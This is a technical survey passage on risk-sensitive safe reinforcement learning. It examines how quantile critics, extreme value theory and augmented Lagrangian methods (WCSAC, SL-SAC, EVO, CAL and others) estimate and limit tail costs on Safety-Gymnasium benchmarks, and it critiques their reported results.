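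Squaring small errors changes what the critic learns. Suppose the discounted future cost is 1 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. With κ = 1, every error is small enough to be squared, so the critic outputs values between 0 and 1 instead of the true quantiles. The true CVaR at the 5% level is 1, but averaging the outputs gives 0.70.

A single regression with this loss can shift a quantile by at most κ. Yang and colleagues used κ = 1 in Safety Gym. A shift of 1 hardly matters for a cost of 100, but the discounted limit in these tasks is about 2.5.

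Repeated updates can make the distortion worse. In *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) point out that the next update treats these blended values as if they were possible outcomes. They first studied the problem with a fully squared loss and found that the predicted spread shrank to almost nothing as information passed from state to state. In a cost critic, this would pull CVaR down towards the mean.

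Before each update, their remedy calculates a set of outcomes that would produce the critic's current outputs, then builds the targets from those outcomes. In a 15-state chain where the agent could fall back to the start at any step, this greatly reduced the errors with both the squared loss and the Huber loss at κ = 1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias and mention this correction, but leave both for future research. According to *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025), a later design that learns quantiles together with the blended values provably converges to the true distribution as their number grows.

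Even the exact quantile loss leaves some error. Rowland and colleagues prove that temporal-difference updates can learn a mean and variance exactly, but not a finite set of quantiles. The Gaussian critic can therefore, in principle, learn both of its numbers exactly, but they don't determine the tail. The quantile critic can represent the tail, but the quantiles it learns are only approximate. Rowland and colleagues' bound on the average error shrinks as the number of quantiles grows. For 32 fixed quantiles, γ = 0.99 and costs of at most 1 per step, the bound is about 1,900, which is too large to guarantee anything because the discounted cost can't exceed 100.

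### Too few bad episodes to learn from

If the data contain no bad episodes, both the Gaussian and the quantile critic learn a CVaR of zero. When bad episodes do occur, only a small part of the training concerns them. For example, if an update draws 32 values of τ, about three fall in the worst tenth.

*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) advises against relying on quantile regression alone because its estimates of rare, extreme values vary so much. It instead proposes modeling the tail with extreme value theory, which can extrapolate to costs beyond those observed, for example with a generalized Pareto distribution.

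Keswani and colleagues derived a bound on the error in CVaR that grows as the agent becomes more cautious. If the root mean square error over all quantiles is e, the error in CVaR over the worst fraction α of outcomes is at most e/√α. With e = 0.5, the bound is 0.7 for the worst half, 1.6 for the worst tenth and 5 for the worst hundredth, which is twice the discounted limit. Lowering the limit by e/√α would compensate, but calculating e requires the true distribution. Keswani and colleagues used the original limit and took the critic's low training loss as a sign that e was small. However, the critic's training targets depend partly on its own predictions, so the loss can be small even if every prediction is too low.

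This may be why both groups used α = 0.5 in their main experiments. That value makes CVaR easier to estimate but removes much of the protection. The policy with a cost of 100 in 5% of episodes has a CVaR of 10 at that level, well within a limit of 25.

### Averaging over stored states

The CVaR limit should apply to whole episodes, from their first step. WCSAC's multiplier instead uses the average Γ over states from the replay buffer. Yang and colleagues argue that this is valid when discounting is strong or episodes are very long, because every state can then count as a starting point. They add that it also works well in practice when neither condition holds.

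For an average cost, this substitution mainly affects how much weight early and late costs receive, but for CVaR it can remove the tail altogether. Suppose that 5% of layouts are so crowded that the robot always incurs a cost of 100, while the others cost nothing, and that the robot can see from the start which kind of layout it is in. The cost from any starting state is then certain, so its CVaR is either 100 or 0. The average of these CVaRs over starting states is 5, the same as the mean cost, even though the worst 5% of episodes cost 100. Even a perfect critic would produce this result, because it measures only the uncertainty that remains once the robot has seen the state.

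The policy still receives a large penalty in the crowded layouts as long as λ is above zero. But λ falls because the average cost of 5 is below the limit of 25.

Another difficulty is that a critic predicts only the cost still to come. A robot that has already had 24 violations needs to act more cautiously than one that has had none, but the critic makes the same prediction for both if they are in the same position. For this reason, *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) adds a record of accumulated cost to the state.

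### Setting the multiplier from observed costs

Keswani and colleagues argue that if the critic underestimates the tail of the cost distribution early in training, WCSAC's penalty stays too small. Their algorithm, Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic (SL-SAC), stores recent episode costs and updates the multiplier using their CVaR instead of the critic's estimate.

Suppose the list contains 19 episodes with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 100. The mean is 5, and CVaR at the 10% level is 50, the average of the two worst episodes. With a limit of 25, an update based on the mean would lower the multiplier, but one based on this CVaR raises it. At the 50% level, CVaR is 10, the average of the ten worst episodes, so the multiplier falls.

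The costs are undiscounted totals for whole episodes, so there is no need to convert the limit or to average over stored states. The policy still relies on a quantile critic, and a short list can miss rare episodes.

The "Langevin" in SL-SAC's name refers to the random noise it adds to the updates of its three pairs of reward critics. The noise is meant to keep the critics different from one another and stop them from settling on solutions that generalise poorly. Keswani and colleagues tried the same noise on the cost critic, but it made training less stable.

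SL-SAC was tested on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and α = 0.5. Six tasks have a speed limit, and the other four involve steering around obstacles or staying between walls. Each algorithm had five training runs and 30 test episodes. Each table entry gives the return and then the mean cost.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | WCSAC, quantile | SL-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,707 / 13.7 | 2,846 / 10.6 | 3,104 / 3.6 |
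| HalfCheetah | 2,777 / 7.2 | 2,814 / 0.0 | 2,828 / 0.0 |
| Walker2d | 2,582 / 28.2 | 2,705 / 29.1 | 3,004 / 5.1 |
| Swimmer | 14.1 / 26.9 | 18.2 / 16.3 | 13.1 / 2.4 |
| Humanoid | 5,142 / 0.3 | 2,995 / 7.2 | 5,184 / 0.0 |
| Hopper | 935 / 18.6 | 1,040 / 15.4 | 1,293 / 12.5 |
| CarCircle1 | 19.6 / 29.3 | 17.0 / 15.8 | 17.7 / 8.9 |
| CarGoal1 | 11.9 / 17.3 | 10.3 / 6.8 | 22.2 / 10.1 |
| PointCircle1 | 71.6 / 29.0 | 36.4 / 10.7 | 46.7 / 19.2 |
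| PointGoal1 | 15.0 / 20.0 | 5.5 / 3.2 | 11.0 / 16.9 |

SL-SAC's mean cost was under the limit on all ten tasks. On seven, it was the lowest among six off-policy algorithms, counting a tie with WCSAC on HalfCheetah. SL-SAC had a higher return than WCSAC on nine tasks.

These results don't show that using observed costs explains the difference between SL-SAC and WCSAC. WCSAC exceeded the limit only on Walker2d and had a lower cost than SL-SAC on three of the four navigation tasks, so there is little sign that its penalty stayed too small. The two algorithms also differ in their reward critics. Keswani and colleagues varied the optimisers, the number of critics and the risk level, but didn't run SL-SAC with a multiplier based on the cost critic.

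The table also reports only mean costs, not the costs of the worst episodes, which are the most relevant for a method designed to limit bad episodes. The spread between training runs suggests that some policies were unsafe even on average. On Hopper, the mean cost was 12.5 with a reported error of 23.4, and on PointCircle1 it was 19.2 with an error of 20.2. Errors that large would be impossible if all five policies had an average cost between 0 and 25.

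Another test used MetaDrive, a driving simulator with random roads and traffic, and a limit of 0.1 collisions or departures from the road per episode. SL-SAC had the lowest average cost, but every algorithm remained over the limit. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to unpredictable traffic. In a separate comparison of risk levels from 0.2 to 1, lower levels reduced the average training cost with little loss of return.

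### Measuring the worst tenth

Tetteh and Fleming measured costs in the worst episodes, which the earlier tables leave out. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten with the highest costs, again with a cost limit of 25. On PointGoal1, CPO had a mean cost of 19 but averaged 139 in its worst tenth of episodes. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean of 48 and averaged 116 in its worst tenth.

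They then tried to bring the worst tenth of episodes under the limit on that task. One approach kept an ordinary critic and set the multiplier from the CVaR of the last ten training episodes. Another combined the same kind of multiplier with a quantile critic, much like the cost side of SL-SAC, and trained more often on high-cost steps because they were rare. Neither approach met the limit. As the penalty grew, the return approached zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130. On PointButton1, that average stayed between 200 and 420.

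Each setting had only one training run, and the algorithms weren't exact copies of WCSAC or SL-SAC. Still, the multiplier came from observed costs, so its source is unlikely to explain the failure. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards lie where the robot has to go, so no penalty can separate the risky actions from the useful ones.

The same study retested the Gaussian WCSAC on four speed-limit tasks, which were easier, using α = 0.1 and a fixed multiplier. It kept the worst tenth of episodes within the limit in every run on HalfCheetah and Ant, although its return on Ant was negative. The average cost of the worst tenth was 34 on Walker2d and 180 on Hopper. The study's own algorithm, which has a quantile critic, succeeded in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper. A version that penalised only the mean cost did too, so a CVaR penalty wasn't necessary on these tasks.

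Another experiment varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one training run for each number. With one hazard, 90% of episodes stayed within the limit, and the worst tenth had an average cost of 41. With two hazards, 94% stayed within the limit, but the worst tenth had an average cost of 116. The share of episodes over the limit therefore makes the policy with two hazards look safer, even though its bad episodes were much worse.

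## Extreme Value Policy Optimization and the far tail

Among 2,000 episodes, only four belong to the worst 0.2%, so their average cost depends heavily on chance. The worst 200 episodes are enough to show a pattern. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, extrapolates from such moderately bad outcomes to the rarest ones. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces EVO, which uses this theory to add a safety margin to CPO, the algorithm that limits the predicted average cost at every update. Gao, Ding and colleagues' study of underestimated costs is a separate paper.

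### Excesses over a threshold

Suppose we keep only the episodes that cost more than a threshold u and subtract u from each cost. With u = 50, costs of 53, 58 and 81 leave excesses of 3, 8 and 31. According to the central theorem of this method, the distribution of the excesses approaches a generalized Pareto distribution as u rises towards the largest possible cost. In that distribution, an excess is at most y with probability

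H(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ stretches the distribution, and the shape ξ determines how quickly large excesses become rare. At ξ = 0, the formula becomes the exponential distribution, 1 − e^(−y/σ). A positive shape gives a heavier tail with no upper limit, while a negative shape limits excesses to at most σ/|ξ|.

Solving H(y) = p for y gives the p-quantile of the excesses:

q_p = (σ/ξ)((1 − p)^(−ξ) − 1).

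With a scale of 10 and a shape of 0.2, the 90% quantile is 50 × (10^0.2 − 1), or about 29, so 90% of the episodes over the threshold exceed it by less than about 29. The quantile depends strongly on the shape, especially further out in the tail.

| Shape ξ (scale 10) | 90% quantile of the excesses | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 18.5 | 30.1 |
| 0 | 23.0 | 46.1 |
| 0.2 | 29.2 | 75.6 |
| 0.5 | 43.2 | 180 |

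The theorem assumes independent observations from a single distribution. It also requires that the largest of n costs drawn from that distribution, suitably shifted and rescaled, approach a limiting distribution as n grows (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024, *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*). Pickands (1975) noted in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics* that all common continuous distributions meet this condition.

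The costs in robot benchmarks fit this theory only loosely. They are usually whole numbers, and an episode of 1,000 steps can have at most 1,000 unsafe steps. A cost with a maximum can't have a positive shape parameter in the limit, so a heavy-tailed fit is at best an approximation for moderate thresholds. The theorem doesn't apply to the policy with a cost of 100 in 5% of episodes and zero in the rest, because every excess over a threshold of 25 is exactly 75, which no generalized Pareto distribution can reproduce.

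### How EVO builds its margin

EVO collects episodes with the current policy and uses their average cost as the threshold. It fits σ and ξ to the excesses by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed excesses most probable. It then adds a quantile of the fitted distribution to CPO's constraint:

predicted average cost + q_p ≤ d, with p = ν/(1 − μ).

Here μ is the share of episodes at or below the average, and ν is the additional share that the margin should cover. If 60% of episodes lie at or below the average and ν is 0.36, then p is 0.36/0.40 = 0.9. The average plus the margin should exceed the cost of 96% of episodes.

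With a scale of 10 and a shape of 0.2, the margin is 29, which exceeds the usual limit of 25, so no policy can satisfy the constraint. In that case EVO, like CPO, makes an update that only reduces cost. As the policy becomes safer, the excesses shrink. If the scale falls to 3 and the shape stays the same, the margin is 8.8, so the constraint allows an average cost of up to 16.2.

EVO calculates the margin before it updates the policy, so the margin seems to stay fixed during the update. EVO then behaves like CPO with a lower cost limit. The update pushes the policy towards a lower average cost, but it does not directly push it towards milder bad episodes.

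EVO takes two further steps to address the scarcity of extreme samples. One is to replay them more often. A stored sample's priority is its quantile level in the fitted cost distribution plus its quantile level in a similar distribution for rewards. A sample at the 95% level for cost and the 50% level for reward has a priority of 1.45, so EVO replays it almost five times as often as one at the 20% and 10% levels.

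The other step adds samples from earlier policies to the fit. Because the current policy may choose the same actions more or less often, EVO multiplies each old cost by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. This gives the right average but can distort the tail. Suppose 5% of old episodes cost 100, the rest cost nothing, and the current policy takes the action that causes the cost half as often. Then 2.5% of episodes should cost 100, but EVO's formula produces a cost of 50 in 5% of episodes. The average is 2.5 either way, but the worst cost is halved. Standard importance sampling would keep the cost at 100 and count each of these episodes as half an episode.

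### What "zero violation" means

Gao and colleagues prove that the average cost after an update is at most the limit minus the margin plus the excess in CPO's bound. If the margin is at least as large as that excess, the average cost stays within the limit. "Zero-violation range" is their name for the value of ν at which the margin equals the excess.

This guarantee covers only the average cost, so the policy that incurs a cost of 100 in 5% of episodes would count as having no violation, because its average cost is 5.

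The required margin can also be impossibly large. EVO uses the same γ and δ as the earlier example of CPO's bound, where a small policy change gave an excess of at least 134, more than five times the limit.

In training, EVO doesn't set ν to the zero-violation range anyway. It adjusts ν by the rule

ν ← max(0, ν + η(J_c − d)),

where J_c is the average cost and η is a step size. This is the same rule that a Lagrangian method uses for its multiplier. Whenever the average cost is below the limit, ν shrinks, and at ν = 0 the margin disappears and only CPO's constraint remains. EVO would therefore gradually remove the margin for the policy with an average of 5, even though its bad episodes cost four times the limit. The fitted tail affects the size of the margin, but the average cost decides whether there is one.

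A second theorem, which does concern individual episodes, states that an episode is less likely to exceed the limit with EVO than with a constraint on the average, and that the difference in probability is exactly the zero-violation range. However, the proof calculates the share of episodes above the average by applying the distribution fitted to the excesses to the entire cost. With an average of 20, a scale of 10 and a shape of 0.2, that gives 1.4^(−5), or 19%. If the costs were spread symmetrically around their average, the true share would be 50%.

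### Results on eight robot tasks

The experiments covered four navigation tasks and four speed-limit tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. They used a cost limit of 25, six random seeds and 10 million training steps. The main baselines were CPO, WCSAC, Sauté and Simmer. Sauté and Simmer add the remaining cost allowance to the state, so the policy can become more careful as the allowance runs out.

On the navigation tasks, the policies started above the limit, but EVO soon brought the average cost under 25 and kept it there. On the speed-limit tasks, EVO started under the limit and stayed there. CPO exceeded the limit on PointGoal1, and WCSAC exceeded it on CarCircle1 and HalfCheetah. EVO's returns were similar to CPO's and higher than those of WCSAC and Sauté. In additional runs, PPO-Lagrangian and another Lagrangian method, RCPO, often exceeded the limit.

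Gao and colleagues describe EVO's record as zero constraint violations, but their curves show average costs.

The paper also reports a score that takes individual episodes into account. This score is the average return during training divided by the sum of a constant and the share of episodes that violated the constraint. The paper normalises the scores so that those of the five methods add up to about 1 on each task.

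| Task | EVO | CPO | Sauté | Simmer | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 0.267 | 0.169 | 0.190 | 0.212 | 0.163 |
| CarCircle1 | 0.237 | 0.147 | 0.229 | 0.228 | 0.156 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.275 | 0.175 | 0.192 | 0.186 | 0.172 |
| PointCircle1 | 0.236 | 0.186 | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.211 |
| Ant | 0.250 | 0.132 | 0.245 | 0.244 | 0.129 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.233 | 0.166 | 0.231 | 0.224 | 0.146 |
| Humanoid | 0.219 | 0.168 | 0.213 | 0.214 | 0.186 |
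| Swimmer | 0.213 | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.212 | 0.180 |

EVO has the highest score on seven tasks, but it is far ahead of every other method only on the two goal tasks. On the speed-limit tasks, Sauté and Simmer do almost as well.

The scores don't show how often each method violated the constraint. On Ant, EVO's score is 1.9 times CPO's. If the two methods had the same return, and CPO violated the constraint in half its episodes while EVO never did, the constant would have to be about 0.56 to produce that ratio. A constant that large would hide most differences in safety. If the constant was small, EVO must also have violated the constraint in a fair number of episodes, unless its return was much lower than CPO's.

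The comparison with WCSAC is also weaker than it looks. Gao and colleagues cite the 2021 version and describe its critic as Gaussian, so they didn't test EVO against the later version with a quantile critic. Their settings for WCSAC include a clip ratio, a PPO parameter that soft actor-critic doesn't have, so the baseline may have been an on-policy adaptation rather than the published algorithm.

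When Gao and colleagues replaced the fitted margin with a constant quantile constraint, the policy still met the limit but earned less reward. The fit seems to have helped mainly by avoiding excessive caution. A margin that adapted to the average cost without a tail model might have done the same, but they didn't test one. Removing the extra replay of extreme samples also reduced performance, and removing the old samples made the fitted distribution vary more.

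### Fitting a tail to 20 samples

The theorem requires a high threshold, but EVO sets it at the average. For a symmetric distribution, half of all episodes lie above the average, and most of those are ordinary. Davar and colleagues note that a low threshold biases the fit because the excesses don't yet follow the limiting distribution, while a high one leaves few excesses to fit. Their program tests thresholds from the 79% to the 98% quantile and picks one above which the fit is acceptable.

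Gao and colleagues found that the generalized Pareto distribution fit the costs in training data from eight tasks better than a normal distribution did. They acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme costs are only slightly higher than normal ones, because the threshold is then too low for the theorem to apply.

It is also doubtful that the samples are independent. EVO's formula for old samples uses the probability of a single action, which suggests that each sample is the future cost from one step rather than the cost of a whole episode. Samples from neighbouring steps of the same episode would then share almost all their cost, so 20 of them would contain much less information than 20 separate episodes.

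The main experiments fitted the distribution to 20 samples. In a separate test with 10, 20, 50 and 100 samples, larger samples generally led to better compliance with the limit. Ten samples were enough on PointCircle1, but on PointGoal1 EVO met the limit consistently only with more than 20. The fitting took about 8 seconds in a training run of almost 12 hours, so computing time is no reason to keep the sample that small.

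A policy can meet a limit on average cost even if the fitted tail is inaccurate, so this test doesn't show that 20 samples are enough to estimate a tail. With a scale of 10 and a shape of 0.2, the margin of 29 has a standard error of about 8 for 20 independent excesses and 12 for 10, according to standard large-sample formulas. Estimating the 90% quantile directly from 20 excesses would give a standard error of about 11, so fitting the tail helps, but the estimate is still imprecise.

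Gao and colleagues claim a larger gain in precision. They prove that estimating a quantile from the excesses has lower variance than quantile regression on all the costs. With 60% of episodes below the threshold and ν = 0.36, their formulas imply that the variance falls by more than 60%. But this comparison uses the same number of samples for both methods, and if only 40% of episodes exceed the threshold, collecting 20 excesses takes 50 episodes. For equal numbers of episodes, the variance falls by 6%, and this depends on knowing the threshold's exact quantile level.

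Small samples also reintroduce underestimation. *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors* (Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson, 2025) studied maximum likelihood predictions of weather extremes, which underestimate how often future extremes will occur because they treat the fitted parameters as exact. EVO fits its tail in the same way, so it may have the same bias.

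### A fitted tail inside the critic

*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* had applied the theorem two years earlier, to a critic's predictions rather than to episode costs. Its algorithm, EVAC, uses a quantile critic and fits a separate generalized Pareto distribution for every state and action. It builds training targets from the critic's ordinary quantiles 96% of the time. The other 4% of the time, it draws an excess from the fitted distribution and adds it to the critic's 96% quantile.

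The tests penalised risky behaviour only occasionally. A simulated HalfCheetah, for instance, had a 5% chance of losing 50 points at each step above a certain speed. EVAC's agents spent 2.9% of their steps above that speed, compared with 17–41% for three methods that used quantile regression alone. In a Safety Gym task with one large hazard, the corresponding shares were 0% and 11–18%. Each result comes from five trained agents. On the Walker2d robot, EVAC's caution lowered its return, which was 173 compared with 588 for the best baseline.

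Rarer penalties made the problem harder for EVAC too. On HalfCheetah, its share of steps above the speed threshold rose from 1.1% to 6.4% when the penalty probability fell from 10% to 3%. When the fitted tail started at the 90% quantile instead of the 96% quantile, the share was 35%, although it varied widely between agents.

EVAC predicted returns more accurately than the other methods. On HalfCheetah, the average gap between its predicted and actual return distributions was 15, compared with 38–58 for the others. The fitted tail may not explain all of this difference, because each critic predicted the returns of a different policy, and a policy that avoids random penalties has more predictable returns.

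EVAC also fits its tail to the critic's own upper quantiles rather than to observed penalties. If the critic has not been trained on any penalties and predicts none, the excesses will not reflect them.

### Rare losses in option hedging

Davar and colleagues applied the theorem to financial losses, which suit it better because they are continuous and can be very large. There is no separate limit on cost in their problem. The aim is to minimise CVaR, the average loss in the worst cases, which for a threshold u they estimate as

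CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × (1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ),

where s is the share of losses above u divided by the share of worst cases in question. Suppose 200 of 2,000 losses exceed 50, and the excesses have a scale of 10 and a shape of 0.2. For the worst 0.2%, s is 0.1/0.002 = 50, and the estimate is about 137. It draws on 200 losses, whereas a direct average would use four.

They first tested this on simulated losses that followed a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, with shapes of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The fitted estimate led to the best policy faster than the direct average, and its advantage grew as the shape increased. Then they trained the program to hedge a stock option to minimise the worst 0.1% of losses. With 1,000 simulated price paths per update, the direct average depended on a single path. The fitted estimate did better with both 1,000 and 10,000 paths, especially with 1,000. Neither method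 settled on exactly the best policy, which Davar and colleagues attribute to bias in both estimates.

Their policies had only one adjustable parameter, because the method needs a separate simulation for each parameter. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, removed this restriction by simultaneously calculating how the fitted CVaR changes with each weight of a neural network. Their update can therefore favour a policy because its tail is thinner, which EVO's update cannot do. If no threshold gives an acceptable fit, the program uses the direct average instead.

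Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained networks to hedge an option on a stock whose price occasionally jumps. In 100,000 new simulations, the networks trained with the fitted tail and those trained with the direct average had the same mean error, −1.31, where a positive error is a loss. They then selected 3,000 price paths on which the option's payoff was in its top 0.1%. On these paths, the mean loss was 10.03 with the fitted tail and 17.49 with the direct average, and the largest losses were 84 and 114, respectively.

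This advantage persisted with training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths, but neither method clearly improved with more data. In four training runs, the fitted tail reduced CVaR faster at first, but after about 20 of the 50 rounds, the two methods had almost the same CVaR. As Pérez Mendoza and Godin point out, the large difference on the 3,000 selected paths therefore does not mean an equally large reduction in overall risk. A policy can also have its worst losses on paths where the option's payoff is unremarkable.

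### When mild episodes give no warning

Extrapolation works if the rarest episodes are more severe versions of moderately bad ones. A robot that regularly clips the edges of hazards may occasionally drive through several of them, and its milder episodes contain information about the worst ones. But suppose the robot can also get stuck in a hazard for 600 steps, at a cost of 600, and this hasn't happened yet. If its observed costs exceed a threshold of 15 by amounts with a scale of 3 and a shape of 0, the 99.9% quantile of the excesses is about 21. The fit therefore puts the 99.9% quantile at a total cost of around 36, far below the cost of getting stuck.

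*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Canary, which extends CPO with Cantelli's inequality instead of fitting a tail. The inequality limits how much of any distribution can lie far above its mean. Keeping the mean episode cost plus 4.36 standard deviations within the cost limit is enough to ensure that at most 5% of episodes exceed it.

For the policy that costs 100 in 5% of episodes, this sum is 5 + 4.36 × 21.8, or 100, which is the cost of a bad episode. The bound holds for every distribution, so it is often much too conservative. If costs are normally distributed, 1.64 standard deviations are enough. Tangri and Calliess report that Canary was the only method in their experiments to meet its constraint reliably during training. Canary still has to estimate the mean and variance from data, so it can't account for a kind of bad episode that hasn't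 occurred.

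## Off-policy training: SAC-Lagrangian, CAL and COX-Q

EVO and Canary build on CPO, an on-policy method. Off-policy methods need far fewer environment steps, but they depend more on a cost critic trained mostly on data from earlier policies.

### Measuring the critic's error

Wu and colleagues measured the error of SAC-Lagrangian's cost critic during training on two tasks, PointButton2 and Hopper. They ran the current policy for 100 test episodes, averaged the discounted cost and subtracted this average from the critic's estimate, so a negative error means the critic underestimates the cost. In PointButton2, the Point robot has to press the right button among obstacles. In Hopper, a one-legged robot hops forward, and the cost of each step is the robot's speed.

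The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policies broke their limits. For PointButton2, Wu and colleagues plot the gap between estimated and true cost on an axis that extends to −10. With the usual discounted limit of 2.5, an underestimate of only 2.5 would make a policy with twice the allowed cost appear to meet the limit.

Every step in Hopper has a cost, so rare violations can't explain the gap there. The result fits Wu and colleagues' explanation that training pushes the policy toward actions with low predicted cost. Early in training, cost estimates that start near zero and rise slowly may also contribute to the gap.

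Wu and colleagues also don't specify which states the critic's estimates cover. The test average starts from the first step of each episode, when a navigating robot is often still clear of obstacles. If the critic's estimates instead cover states from whole episodes, the real gap on PointButton2 could be larger than the measured one.

### How old data make it worse

The buffer may hold few of the actions the current policy would take, for example if earlier policies passed hazards at a distance and the current one drives close to them. The critic then has to extrapolate when it computes its training targets, and its errors grow. Wu and colleagues argue that larger errors produce a larger underestimate. In the earlier example of five equally costly actions, raising the standard deviation of the errors from 2 to 4 doubles the average underestimate, from 2.3 to 4.7.

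New experience corrects these errors slowly. If the policy changed 10,000 steps ago and the buffer holds a million steps, only two or three of the 256 steps in a typical batch come from the new behaviour.

Old data can also push the multiplier in the wrong direction, because the multiplier depends on the average predicted cost over stored states. Suppose three quarters of those states come from a cautious earlier policy that stayed in open areas, and the rest come from the current policy. If the predicted cost averages 2.0 in the older states and 3.0 in the current ones, the overall average is 2.25, which is under the discounted limit of 2.5. The multiplier then falls even though the current policy is over the limit. Reckless earlier policies would have the opposite effect, so old data alone can't explain a consistent underestimate.

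### CAL's upper estimate

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), adds a safety margin to the predicted cost. It trains several cost critics at once, six for Safety Gym tasks and four for speed tasks, and calculates

Q_upper = mean of the predictions + k × their standard deviation.

The policy and the multiplier use Q_upper in place of a single prediction. The critics have the same architecture and train on the same data, but start from different random weights. k is 0.5 on all but one task.

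In an earlier example, the true discounted cost was 2.8, the estimate was 2.4 and the limit was 2.5, so the multiplier fell when it should have risen. Suppose six critics now predict 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7. Their mean is still 2.4, and their standard deviation is 0.24. The upper estimate is 2.52 with k = 0.5, which is just high enough to make the multiplier rise, and 2.88 with k = 2.

The margin depends on how much the critics disagree, not on how wrong they are. If all six predicted between 2.39 and 2.41, the upper estimate would stay at about 2.4 and the multiplier would still fall. Each critic also computes its training targets from its own predictions, without the margin, so an underestimate can still accumulate inside each critic. CAL compensates only when it combines the critics' predictions into the upper estimate.

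The disagreement also doesn't measure how much costs vary between episodes. If a policy incurs a cost of 100 in 5% of episodes and nothing in the rest, well-trained critics would all predict the average of 5, so the margin would be close to zero however bad the worst episodes were.

### The augmented Lagrangian

CAL's other addition makes the penalty react faster than an ordinary multiplier allows. The augmented Lagrangian method, an older technique from constrained optimisation, adds a penalty proportional to the square of the gap between the estimated cost and the limit. In the policy update, this amounts to replacing λ with a corrected multiplier,

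λ̃ = max(0, λ + ρ(Q_upper − d)),

where Q_upper is averaged over a batch and ρ sets the strength of the correction.

With λ = 1, ρ = 10 and a limit of 2.5, a cost estimate of 2.6 immediately doubles the penalty to 2.0. An estimate of 2.45 halves it, and an estimate of 2.4 removes it. An ordinary multiplier with a step size of 0.1 would move only to 1.01, 0.995 and 0.99, respectively.

Because the corrected multiplier reacts faster, an accurate cost estimate is even more important. In the example with a true cost of 2.8 and an estimate of 2.4, the multiplier drops to zero at once instead of over a hundred updates.

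Wu and colleagues expect the two additions to help each other. They prove that, with a large enough ρ, changes in the policy and the multiplier become smaller near a locally optimal policy. Most new data then come from near that policy, so the critics' estimates there move closer together, the margin shrinks, and the policy can use more of its cost allowance. In their tests, the upper estimate approached the measured cost as the critics' disagreement fell towards zero.

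However, the proof applies the limit to the upper estimate of the cost. If that estimate is too low, training can settle just as steadily on a policy whose true cost exceeds the limit.

### CAL's benchmark results

The main comparison tested CAL on five Safety Gym tasks that involve pushing buttons or a box and on four speed tasks, with six random seeds each. The off-policy baselines were CVPO, the 2021 version of WCSAC, and SAC-PIDLag, a SAC-Lagrangian whose multiplier also responds to the size and trend of the excess cost. CAL outperformed all three on every task in separate test episodes.

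CAL trained for between 100,000 and 500,000 steps, while the on-policy baselines trained for 5 million. Its rewards were comparable to those of the best on-policy algorithm on each task, and none of the five on-policy algorithms met the cost limit on all the tasks. One of them, IPO, earned more reward than CAL on several Safety Gym tasks but did clearly worse on the speed tasks.

Wu and colleagues plotted the costs incurred during training separately from the test costs. CAL's training costs became steadier over time and moved closer to the limit, and CAL had fewer violations than the baselines.

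CAL typically makes 20 updates per environment step, far more than the baselines do by default. To check whether this explained its advantage, the researchers reran the off-policy baselines on two tasks with 1, 10 and 20 updates per step. More updates increased the baselines' rewards but did not help them meet the limit.

They also varied the settings on three tasks: Hopper, PointButton2 and CarButton1. Larger values of k generally reduced both test and training cost, but too large a value limited the reward. The best evidence that the margin itself matters comes from setting k = 0. CAL still averaged several critics and used the corrected multiplier, but it had many more violations, and its final policies exceeded the cost limit on PointButton2 and CarButton1.

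With ρ = 0, cost and reward oscillated severely. Increasing ρ reduced the oscillations but slowed learning. The best value depends on the task, and the main experiments used 10 for most tasks, 100 for Ant and 1,000 for HalfCheetah and Humanoid. The number of critics mattered less, although adding critics helped on CarButton2, one of the harder tasks.

### A test on advertising auctions

Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, where the policy multiplies each bid made for 47,244 advertisers by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Its reward is the amount the advertisers pay, and each advertiser must receive a minimum return on that spending. The policy stayed fixed for a week at a time while the platform collected 51.2 million bidding records, then trained on them before the next week began.

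The table gives Wu and colleagues' reported results for four weeks. Each entry shows the normalised payments, then the percentage of violations. CUP is an on-policy method.

| Week | WCSAC | CVPO | CUP | SAC-PIDLag | CAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 / 30.4 | 374 / 31.7 | 433 / 31.9 | 368 / 32.3 | 656 / 30.6 |
| 2 | 96 / 25.5 | 92 / 23.4 | 117 / 22.6 | 105 / 25.8 | 373 / 23.0 |
| 3 | 0 / 22.6 | 25 / 21.4 | 59 / 20.9 | 30 / 23.1 | 209 / 18.2 |
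| 4 | 26 / 22.7 | 51 / 20.5 | 96 / 19.5 | 58 / 23.1 | 226 / 17.3 |

CAL had the highest payments every week and the fewest violations in the last two weeks. The normalised figures don't establish that its payments were several times as high as the others', because WCSAC's value of exactly 0 in week 3 suggests that the normalisation subtracts the lowest figure. If it does, the ratios between the figures mean little.

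Even in week 4, CAL violated the requirement in 17% of cases. The test is also weak evidence about rare dangers, because an advertiser's return comes from many ordinary sales, which provide plenty of data on the constraint.

### When all the critics agree on too low a value

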